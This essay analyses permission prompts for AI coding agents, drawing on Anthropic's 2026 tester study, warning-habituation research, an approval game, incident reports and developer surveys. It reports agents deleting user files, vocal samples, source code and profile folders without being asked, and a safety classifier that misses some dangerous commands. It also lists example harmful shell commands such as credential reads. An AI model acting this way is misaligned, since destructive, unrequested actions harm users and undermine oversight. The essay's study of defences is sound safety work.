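Someone answering a permission prompt decides once and may be unable to undo a wrong approval, whereas a programmer who doubts an agent's code can run it again with different input. In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how often people decide correctly when the command is dangerous.

### The study and its counts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

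The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also put the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the tester alone stopped 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
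| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check each command in addition to the classifier would have caught only six more in this study, raising the total from 937 to 943 (89.0% to 89.6%). Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

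### The decline during a session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This drop is the study's best evidence of approval fatigue, a decline in care over a long run of permission prompts. Testers don't forget how to read a command during one session, so if they refused fewer commands later, they were probably paying less attention.

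However, fatigue during the session explains only a few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the 17% rate seen early in the session, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved the command.

Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late, or whether they were randomly assigned to do so. The overall rate of 13.6% implies that at most about 300 did, assuming that no group did better than the early one. Even with only 100 people in the late group, the drop would be too large to be due to chance. But the late group may have been different from the start, since people who rush through their work may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt and might have approved the command at any point.

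### Habits from other dialogs

Habituation means paying less attention to a message after seeing it many times. Fifty harmless prompts could make a user complacent, because they have learned that the agent is usually right, and also habituated, so that they no longer take in the prompt.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier experiment that isolates habituation well. Online workers had to dismiss as many pop-up dialogs as they could by clicking "Yes". After 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, the text changed and told them to click "No", which would let them finish early. Some workers saw an ordinary dialog. For the others, the "Yes" button did not work until they had moved the pointer across the important text.

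| Dialogs before the change | Clicked "No", ordinary dialog | Clicked "No", pointer version | Median time on the last dialog before the change, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 of 99 (28%) | 51 of 93 (55%) | 9.3 seconds |
| 3 | 23 of 104 (22%) | 41 of 93 (44%) | 3.0 seconds |
| 20 | 14 of 94 (15%) | 32 of 87 (37%) | 2.0 seconds |

The new instruction required no knowledge of computers, and following it ended the task early, so people who clicked "Yes" had probably not read it. With the ordinary dialog, the share who followed the instruction fell by almost half as the number of dialogs rose from 1 to 20. Even after a single dialog, 71 of 99 people missed the change. Similarly, most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command early in a session. Moving the pointer across the text roughly doubled the share who noticed the change, but that share still fell with repetition.

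People also bring habits from other programs. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habit; these versions presumably looked less like the dialogs people were used to clicking away.

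More than half of those users took less than eight seconds, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* In Sauro's data from about 2,500 users of other software, the median time on the license page was six seconds. Sauro points out that people who want the software have to accept the license anyway, so they gain little by reading it. Approving a command without reading it is less reasonable, because the user can refuse it and keep using the agent. But someone who has clicked through hundreds of licenses may treat a permission prompt the same way, which would help explain why so few testers refused the command even at the start.

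### Reading a warning without understanding it

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, measured both attention and understanding. Before installing an app, Android phones at the time listed the permissions it requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In an online survey, 17.5% of 308 people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app, and four looked at the list. Ten others knew about the list but did not look, including three who said they used to, and the remaining ten did not know it existed. Android showed these warnings for about 90% of apps, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

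People who looked at the list often misunderstood it. In the survey, only 8 of 302 people correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Those who had reported looking at permissions answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the others. In the interviews, 25 people read the permissions of an app on their own phone and then said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine were right, 14 were wrong and two were unsure, which is no better than guessing. Making the list more noticeable would not have helped the people who read it and still got the answer wrong.

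Felt and colleagues recommended not showing permissions that carry no clear risk, because people who see unnecessary warnings learn that all warnings are unimportant. By the same logic, an agent that asks for approval before every harmless command makes the rare important prompt harder to notice.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found that people also stop heeding warnings they understand. Students had to pass a quiz on which app permissions to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos, and then downloaded apps every weekday for three weeks. They still accepted these permissions more and more often. This increase was much slower for students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. According to BYU News (2018), the news service of the researchers' university, these changes made people heed warnings 20% more often.

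A permission prompt that looked different each time might hold a developer's attention longer for the same reason. It would help beginners less because, unlike these students, they do not know what to refuse.

### Warnings that people did heed

Repetition does not always lead people to ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from going on to a website. The table shows how often people went on anyway:

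| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were nearly always correct. The identity warning often appeared only because a website was set up badly, so users could learn from experience that it was often a false alarm. Permission prompts resemble the identity warning because most of the commands they display are harmless.

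Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common identity error made up 56% of identity warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates, the electronic documents that sites use to prove their identity, were rarer. People clicked through them 57.4% of the time and took longer to decide, though this may be because the warning surprised people who had used the site before without trouble. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. People opened the link to a fuller explanation in only 1.6% of cases.

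Technical skill offered no clear protection. People who used Linux or early test versions of the browsers were probably more skilled, but in several comparisons they clicked through warnings more often. They may have been better at spotting false alarms, or more confident. Either explanation could apply to experienced developers who approve commands quickly.

Felt, by then at Google, worked with Almuhimedi and colleagues to test whether warning design helped explain the gap between the browsers. In their randomized experiment, reported in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), some Chrome users saw the normal identity warning and others saw a copy of Firefox's. People clicked through the normal version 67.9% of the time and the copy 56.1% of the time. The copy left out the confirmation window that followed the real Firefox warning. Including an estimate for that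 window, the researchers attributed 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers to design.

Most of the individual design features they tested did little. A drawing of a policeman did not help, and neither did an extra click, since 98% of the people who took the first step to get past the warning also took the next. The researchers suspected that the difference came from Firefox's wording, its layout or the button it highlighted. Asking "Are you sure?" after every yes to a permission prompt would probably achieve little, because the second yes would soon be as automatic as the first.

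Part of the remaining gap may come from how often people saw the warning. By default, Firefox remembered sites the user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so Chrome users had more chances to get used to it. Remembering approvals is risky for shell commands, because a harmless command and a destructive one can begin the same way.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

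Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have become better at proposing sensible commands. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible. A plan usually comes once, before the work begins, whereas commands interrupt the work dozens of times. Plans are also written in ordinary language and concern what the user wants done, which the user knows better than the agent. An AI's fluent prose often persuades people who cannot check it, but users can compare a plan with what they want.

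Still, rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command, because a user may send back a safe plan to add a step or change the order. If 39% of plans needed changes and only 3% of commands were unwelcome, fully attentive users would produce these same two figures. The comparison does show that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them.

### Sessions that went wrong

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and an AI model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant something easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly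 the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could leave out harm that users had requested.

Unrequested harm of severity 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison was not randomized, so it is much weaker evidence than the study with testers. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and people who chose it may have done different work from people who kept manual approval. Anthropic advises users to review actions personally when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual group contained more of the sessions in which serious harm was possible.

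The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each mode contained serious harm, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal number of harmful sessions. There is no evidence that this happened, but a system might well flag more auto mode sessions if it treated every blocked action as a reason for review.

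Harm in a manual session also does not mean that somebody approved the harmful command at a prompt, because many users have set rules that let whole classes of commands run without approval. The session figures are consistent with the testers' results but would be weak evidence by themselves.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic ran the study, sells Claude Code, and benefits if people believe that its classifier is safer than they are. It does not say what the dangerous commands were. If they were the kind that the classifier handles best, the 89% is too high. Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that it may be slightly high. In the earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be 10% or 25%. Different commands could also have changed the testers' score, though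 probably not by enough to close the gap of 75 percentage points. Neither figure might hold for other commands.

The testers also had no reason to protect the code, because it was not theirs. Akhawe and Felt describe two laboratory studies that suggest how much this can matter. In one, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those who used their own passwords. In the other, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have similarly reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could harm them.

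In Busse and colleagues' main experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correctly signed message they opened and lost the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown sender. Their share of wrong clicks was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of participants with no bonus. If real stakes improved the testers' performance by the same amount, they would refuse 26% to 28% of dangerous commands, still less than a third of the classifier's rate. But the bonus was at most 50 cents, and a developer's own files are worth far more. The testers' 13.6% refusal rate is therefore probably too low for developers working on their own projects, even though knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful.

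Because the code was unfamiliar, the testers also lacked an advantage that users normally have, which is knowing what they agreed to. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined for the earlier post, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users working on their own projects might therefore catch more than 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

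Another gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by contrast, counted both kinds of error for each of the approval screens they compared. Without both, it is impossible to calculate the testers' d′, the measure of how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused safe prompts as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, about 3% of the time, then

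d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

This is about the same as the estimate for the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. If the testers also refused 13.6% of safe commands, their d′ would be zero.

The earlier post does give a false-alarm rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the everyday work of Anthropic's employees. Combined with the 89%, that gives a d′ of about 3.9. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of actions and probably from different versions of the classifier. To match it, the testers would have had to refuse only about one safe command in three million, though the bell-curve assumption behind d′ is unreliable at such extremes. Even without the testers' false-alarm rate, there is little doubt that the classifier was better at telling safe commands from dangerous ones. It is still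 unknown whether the testers were poor judges of commands or were simply inclined to say yes.

The study doesn't show why the testers approved the command, either. Anthropic recorded their answers but reports no reading times and no test of whether they could read shell commands. Its post calls them professional testers in the text and developers in the chart. The decline over a session suggests inattention, but testers who approved the command at the start may not have looked at it, may have been unable to judge it, or may have reasonably decided that it did not matter.

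### The 11% that remain

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, pointed out the day after Anthropic's announcement that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He accepted that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. His objection does not undermine the comparison with the testers, but it shows that a classifier can outperform them without making an agent safe.

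The testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the classifier approved 116. At these rates, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than manual approval only if agents attempted about eight times as many under it. Agents do get more done when nobody has to answer prompts, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its business plans deliver about 25% more finished code changes. That increase is far less than eightfold, although it measures output and not risk.

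A user who relies on the classifier may also check less in other ways. In the British eye-tracking study, experienced readers of mammograms found far fewer of the cancers that their AI tool had failed to mark. If the classifier flags nothing, a developer could assume all is well and not look at what the agent did afterwards. Anthropic did not measure this, because the testers reviewed commands without the classifier's help.

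### The new default

Anthropic announced the study together with a change to Claude Code. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen a different default. At first, Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through cloud providers had to turn on auto mode themselves. On October 22, Anthropic said the new default would extend to most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

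After the change, Claude Code still goes back to asking the user for permission if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These prompts will be rarer, so users should be less habituated to them. They will also appear in sessions where something has probably already gone wrong, and to users who have had less practice reading commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when those actions change high-stakes live systems. According to the earlier post, the switch to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The testers missed more than 86% of dangerous commands, but they had nothing to lose and did not know the project, and many had already answered dozens of prompts. An engineer checking a few changes to a database they maintain is better placed in all these ways. The study tested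 no one in that position, so it cannot show how many dangerous commands such an engineer would catch.

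## An approval game with 409,000 decisions and the commands people misjudge

Anthropic did not publish the commands its testers saw, so its study can't show which kinds people misjudge. In May 2026, the developer behind the software blog scalex.dev released a browser game that gives some idea. Players have 60 seconds to approve or refuse commands that a coding agent proposes. By August, people had played over 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) breaks down the results.

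### Ten commands in a minute

The average game had about ten commands, or one every six seconds. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and players knew that some were. They lost points for approving a dangerous command or refusing a safe one, and the game froze for a couple of seconds after an error.

The average player refused 66.3% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Neither group could damage anything of their own, so the stakes probably don't explain the gap. The most obvious difference is that the players were looking for danger, so many of the testers might have recognized the command if they had expected one like it. The comparison is rough, though, because the commands were different and many players had found the game through Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

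Some of the other results depend heavily on how short the game is. About 35% of players caught every dangerous command, but a typical game had only three or four dangerous commands. A player with a two-in-three chance of catching each one would catch three out of three in about 30% of games. Only 20.8% of players caught every dangerous command while refusing at most one in five of the safe ones, and 7% approved everything.

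The miss rate also rose towards the end of a game. Rushing to beat the clock seems a more likely cause than fatigue, which the developer suggests as a possibility. When the developer grouped games by how many commands the player got through, the rise came at the end in every group. If people tired after a certain number of prompts, the rise should have started at about the same prompt for everyone.

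A few people also sent invented scores directly to the game's server, including one for 465 commands in a minute, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (2026). It is unclear whether the analysis excludes these, but a few entries would hardly affect figures based on thousands of decisions.

### Which dangerous commands players approved

| Kind of command | Example | Approved |
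|---|---|---|
| Plainly destructive | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to settings | Adding a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Sending data to an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading files beyond the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

Players who approved everything account for about 7 of the 11.7 percentage points in the first row, if they saw as many destructive commands as other players. Everyone else then missed only about 5%. People who look at `rm -rf /` for even a few seconds nearly always refuse it.

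The last row is more surprising because `cat`, which prints a file, is one of the simplest commands. To see the danger in `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, a player has to know what the file contains and that the agent doesn't need it. Knowing shell syntax helps very little with either.

Some of these "misses" were also reasonable. The game counts `cat ~/.zshrc` as dangerous, and 45.9% of players approved it. The file holds a user's personal shell settings, and many people keep login keys in it. Others don't, and one player objected that he publishes his file. The developer accepts that the risk depends on the user's setup, which the agent can't see. Players who approved the command may have been right about their own computers, so the 35.0% probably overstates how often people misjudged this kind of command.

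### Harmless commands that players refused

Players also refused many commands that the game counts as safe. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it deletes a folder of build output that the next build recreates. They refused `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, which stops whatever program is using network port 3000, 43% of the time. They refused `npm config set registry https://npm.internal` 59% of the time. This command sets npm, the standard JavaScript package installer, to fetch packages from a company's internal source.

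With refusals of both kinds, it is possible to estimate d′, which compares how often people refuse dangerous and safe commands. Two pairs give very different results:

- Destructive commands against clearing build output: z(0.883) − z(0.45) = 1.19 − (−0.13) = 1.32
- Outside-code commands against the package source: z(0.666) − z(0.59) = 0.43 − 0.23 = 0.20

In the first pair, players could tell the commands apart fairly well, even though `rm -rf /` and `rm -rf dist/` start the same way. But a 45% refusal rate is high for a routine clean-up, so some players may have reacted to `rm -rf` and paid little attention to the folder after it. In the second pair, players were almost as likely to refuse the safe command as the dangerous ones.

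Both values are illustrative and probably understate players' overall skill. The developer published these three safe commands because players refused them so often, and did not publish a refusal rate for all safe commands. If that rate were 20%, d′ for the whole game would be about 1.3, and if it were 10%, about 1.7.

The second value is also questionable because the package-source command may not be harmless. In *Continue?* (Wirbelwind, 2026), the game's discussion thread on Hacker News, a player argued that an agent's request to change where packages come from should raise suspicion. The developer, who posts as Wirbelwind, agreed that it was better to set this separately and promised to move the command to the game's "permanent mutation" category, which covers lasting changes. The August analysis still lists it as benign. If the command is actually dangerous, the 59% who refused it were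 right and the d′ of 0.20 is meaningless.

Players in the thread also explained other refusals. One refused to delete a folder because the game didn't show which project the agent was working in. Several refused the `kill` command because they didn't know what was using the port. One of them pointed out that the command could close the user's web browser, or even the agent itself, if either was connected to that port. These players understood the commands but lacked information about the computer, so refusing was reasonable.

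This habit would slow people down at work, though. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches 66% of the dangerous commands and refuses 20% of the safe ones would refuse about 300 safe commands for every dangerous one they catch. Few people would keep this up for long, so the same players would probably refuse fewer dangerous commands in their daily work than they did in the game. On the other hand, they would know their own projects and have more than six seconds to decide.

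### A short command that runs a stored script

The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. `npm run` looks up the word after it in a project file called `package.json` and runs whatever command is listed under that name. The prompt shows even an npm expert only that a stored script will run.

In the game, the stored script sent data to an outside server. Two similar commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, were also among the eight that players missed most often, out of 37 dangerous commands. Players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran outside code.

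However, the game did show players the contents of these scripts, in a log just above the prompt. The developer suspects that players didn't read the log closely. Some may have read it and thought it normal for an analysis tool to send its report to a server. Real prompts often give the user less information than the game did.

The game also counts `npm run build` as safe, and marked one player wrong for refusing it. The player had a point, because `npm run build` works the same way as `npm run analyze`. Another player, quoted in the analysis, described it as "run an arbitrary shell command written in package.json". An agent can often edit a project's files without asking, so if an edit contains a mistake, the user may see only a familiar request to run the build. That request looks the same even if the agent has changed the script since the user last approved it.

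Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that changed a user's audio generation script so that it automatically deleted 50 vocal samples. The deletion destroyed selections the user had made over seven sessions. The command that started the script could have looked the same before and after the change.

### The same command in two folders

Even a command that runs no script can be safe in one folder and destructive in another. `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder except files whose names begin with a dot. In another report, an agent was meant to run it in a subfolder for build output. After the user interrupted the agent, the shell was in the main project folder, and the command ran there instead. An expert would have had to know the shell's current folder to see the problem, and the agent itself was apparently wrong about it.

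Sometimes the problem lies in the files. One agent copied 110 sensitive legal documents and then deleted the originals, which is normally a safe way to move files. But the files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too. Another agent deleted some working folders that contained links to folders elsewhere, and the deletion followed the links and removed parts of the user's Windows profile. The commands in both cases may have contained no error that a reader could find.

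*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines both problems. A user asks an agent to clear the build output and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half runs the clean-up instructions in a project file called the Makefile, and the second half builds the program. In one folder, those instructions delete only build output, but in another, the same request and command also delete the program's source code and saved history.

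A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart. Whether they refuse both, approve both or guess, over many such pairs they will refuse dangerous and safe commands equally often, so their d′ will be zero. Expertise doesn't help, because here the command is as uninformative as the description "Delete old logs".

Wu and colleagues tested this on automatic reviewers, using 102 dangerous tasks and a safe twin of each with the same request and command. One reviewer that judged from the text blocked 8.8% of both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. Another blocked more of the dangerous commands, but also 61.8% of the safe twins. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with models from other companies, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better. But its 89% in Anthropic's study came from commands that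 were clearly dangerous as displayed, and it should not be expected to do as well when the danger is not visible in the command.

### What 290 reports blame on the user's review

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected offer some evidence of how these problems arise outside experiments. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and about 70% came from the issue pages of software projects. In 158 of them, an agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm from it. Zhong and colleagues left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

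To find the causes, the researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 while they checked its work and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the program around it in 218, and the user's review in 105.

Zhong and colleagues coded 80 of the 105 reports as automatic approval, meaning the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and 31 as uninformative prompts, meaning the user couldn't tell from the prompt what the command would do. The two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports had both labels.

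The counts can't establish that automatic approval causes more trouble than uninformative prompts. They leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so a method of approval could appear often just because many people use it. People may also be more likely to report a deleted project than a confusing prompt. A user who approves a harmful command at an ordinary prompt may never realize that the prompt was uninformative.

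The two causes can also reinforce each other. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything automatically, which is plausible, though a collection of reports can't prove it. In one case, an agent repeatedly deleted a user's configuration files with `rm -rf`, and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. Reading the prompts might well have prevented this, because `rm -rf` followed by the name of a file the user needs is fairly easy to recognize. In other cases, reading would have helped little. One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in `setup.py`.

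A command's length is a poor guide to its danger. Zhong and colleagues also show a prompt from Codex for a task that only replaced one word in one file. The proposed command checked that the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. To a beginner it would probably look much more alarming than `python3 setup.py`, although it does far less.

### What reading the shell would not reveal

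AI agents read and write shell commands constantly, so they should be good at spotting such commands if knowledge of the shell is enough. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects, each containing a routine command with a destructive side effect. For example, a clean-up command also deleted the project's documentation, and an installation command reset the project's settings.

Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each did the damage in ten of the 11 projects and stopped to ask the user in the other, after examining the program or scripts that the command would run. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts named the command and not the side effect, so they would have been little help to the user.

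In eight of the projects, the instructions were in readable files, and none of the projects had more than 41 lines of code. The agents could have found the danger by opening a few short files, but they usually ran the command first. The models dated from early 2026, and newer ones may check more often. They would still have to open the files in those eight projects, and in the other three even that would not be enough, because the command ran a compiled program whose source code was not available.

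A person reviewing the prompts has the same task but works much more slowly. A beginner who learned to read shell commands would understand more of the dangerous ones in the game and would know that `npm run build` runs a stored script. But to approve that command safely, they would still have to open `package.json`, read the script and any other files it runs, and check again whenever the agent had edited one of them.

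## Developers at work and when not reading is a reasonable choice

Checking stored scripts this way could take a minute or more per prompt, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. Some developers who skip the check are tired or careless, but others may have sensibly decided to focus their attention elsewhere. This is hard to test in a laboratory, where participants have nothing of their own to lose, so surveys of working developers, usage data and one well-documented accident are more useful.

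### When reading a command pays

Reading a command before approving it saves time on average if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the command is harmful, d is the chance that the reader would spot the harm and refuse, L is the time lost if the harmful command runs, and c is the time it takes to read the command.

Nobody has published a reliable value of p for ordinary work, so these figures are only an illustration. They assume that 1 command in 2,000 is harmful. The table shows p × d × L, the average time saved by reading one command, before subtracting the time spent reading it.

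| Loss if the command runs | d = 0.02 | d = 0.136 | d = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| 100 hours | 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 158 seconds |

The 0.136 is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and the 0.88 is the share of plainly destructive commands that players of the approval game refused. The 0.02 is a guess at the share that someone who understands almost nothing on the screen would refuse.

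A short command takes perhaps five seconds to read. If the worst outcome is four lost hours, only the best readers gain anything from reading it, and they gain about a second per prompt. If the worst outcome is 100 lost hours, reading clearly saves time for them and for someone at the testers' level, but still not for a beginner. Beginners gain least from reading, although they lose just as much when a command goes wrong. A beginner who looked up every part of a command in the manual could judge it as well as the best readers, but if that took two minutes per command, it would be worth doing only when something like 100 hours was at stake.

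Reducing the loss L helps a beginner far more, because it doesn't require skill at reading commands. Under the same assumptions, a backup that cuts a 100-hour loss to one hour saves someone who approves everything about three minutes per prompt on average.

The inequality leaves out false alarms. If a reader refuses one safe command in 50, and each refusal takes a minute to sort out, false alarms add an average of 1.2 seconds per prompt. That is more than the one second that reading saves someone at the testers' level when four hours are at stake. But many of the testers probably didn't read the command, so someone who does may have a higher d than 0.136.

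The biggest gain comes from reading only some of the commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. An AI model classified about 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The agents did many kinds of work besides coding, but suppose all the harmful commands in the illustration fell within a group of that size. Then 1 in 16 commands in the group would be harmful, and reading each one would save even a reader at the testers' level about two minutes on average, with only four hours at stake. The other 99.2% could go through unread. This works only if the user can pick out the risky commands at a glance, which is easy with `rm -rf` but impossible with `cargo build`.

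### How often an agent should stop

Designers face the same trade-off when they decide how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and filling a shopping cart. When the result looked wrong, participants usually retraced the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

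The model that Zhou and colleagues built from this assigns each step a probability of being correct and assumes that one wrong step makes all the later ones wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time the user still needs is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result, D the time to inspect the steps one by one up to the error, F the time to explain the mistake, and R the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, and finds the best next check for each starting point.

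The model's recommended schedule depends mostly on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step task, it includes a check at almost every step when each step is right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each step is right 99% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, once with the model's checks and once with only a check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from runs with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the checks, while runs with late errors took 4.5% more. Every run contained an error, but at the accuracies the model assumed, about a third would have had none. Extra checks only add time to error-free runs, so the real saving would be smaller.

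If only 1 in 2,000 commands goes wrong, the model supports leaving the agent alone until it finishes. But it measures every mistake by the time needed to redo the work, which leaves out permanent losses such as deleted photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that users who check will find the error, but participants in the preliminary study missed it in 5 of 40 runs.

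### Why practitioners approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* studied how people who use coding agents at work answer permission prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, 14 of them daily users, and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

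The interviewees gave several reasons for approving an agent's requests without much thought. One developer did it out of habit, having "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others were in a hurry, including one who had three hours to deliver something and planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another developer felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

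They also considered whether a mistake could be undone. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and preferred to do any deletions personally. In the survey, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most (82%) were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, where an agent can do less damage. These answers fit the inequality, because people say they read more when L is large and less when it is small.

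However, the survey records what people say they do. Its participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and people who care about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands far less often than these answers suggest.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, compared how developers treat an agent's code with how they treat its actions. It recruited developers through social media and an online panel, and analyzed 203 of 583 submissions after excluding the rest as incomplete, careless or suspicious. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

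The 61% were not necessarily negligent. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and someone who does this for web searches but reads every deletion would count among the 61%. But for each of the seven kinds of action, which included running destructive or privileged commands, at least 21% of developers said they often approved it without close review, which is harder to explain as a sensible use of attention.

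Developers may check code more carefully than approval prompts because code gives them something to check. They can read a diff, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, when they have time, whereas a prompt interrupts their work and requires a decision about something that has not happened yet. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review, though they may simply be more careful people.

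### What they watch instead

Many practitioners supervise agents in other ways. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the 107 survey respondents could choose several:

| How practitioners oversee an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect it while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
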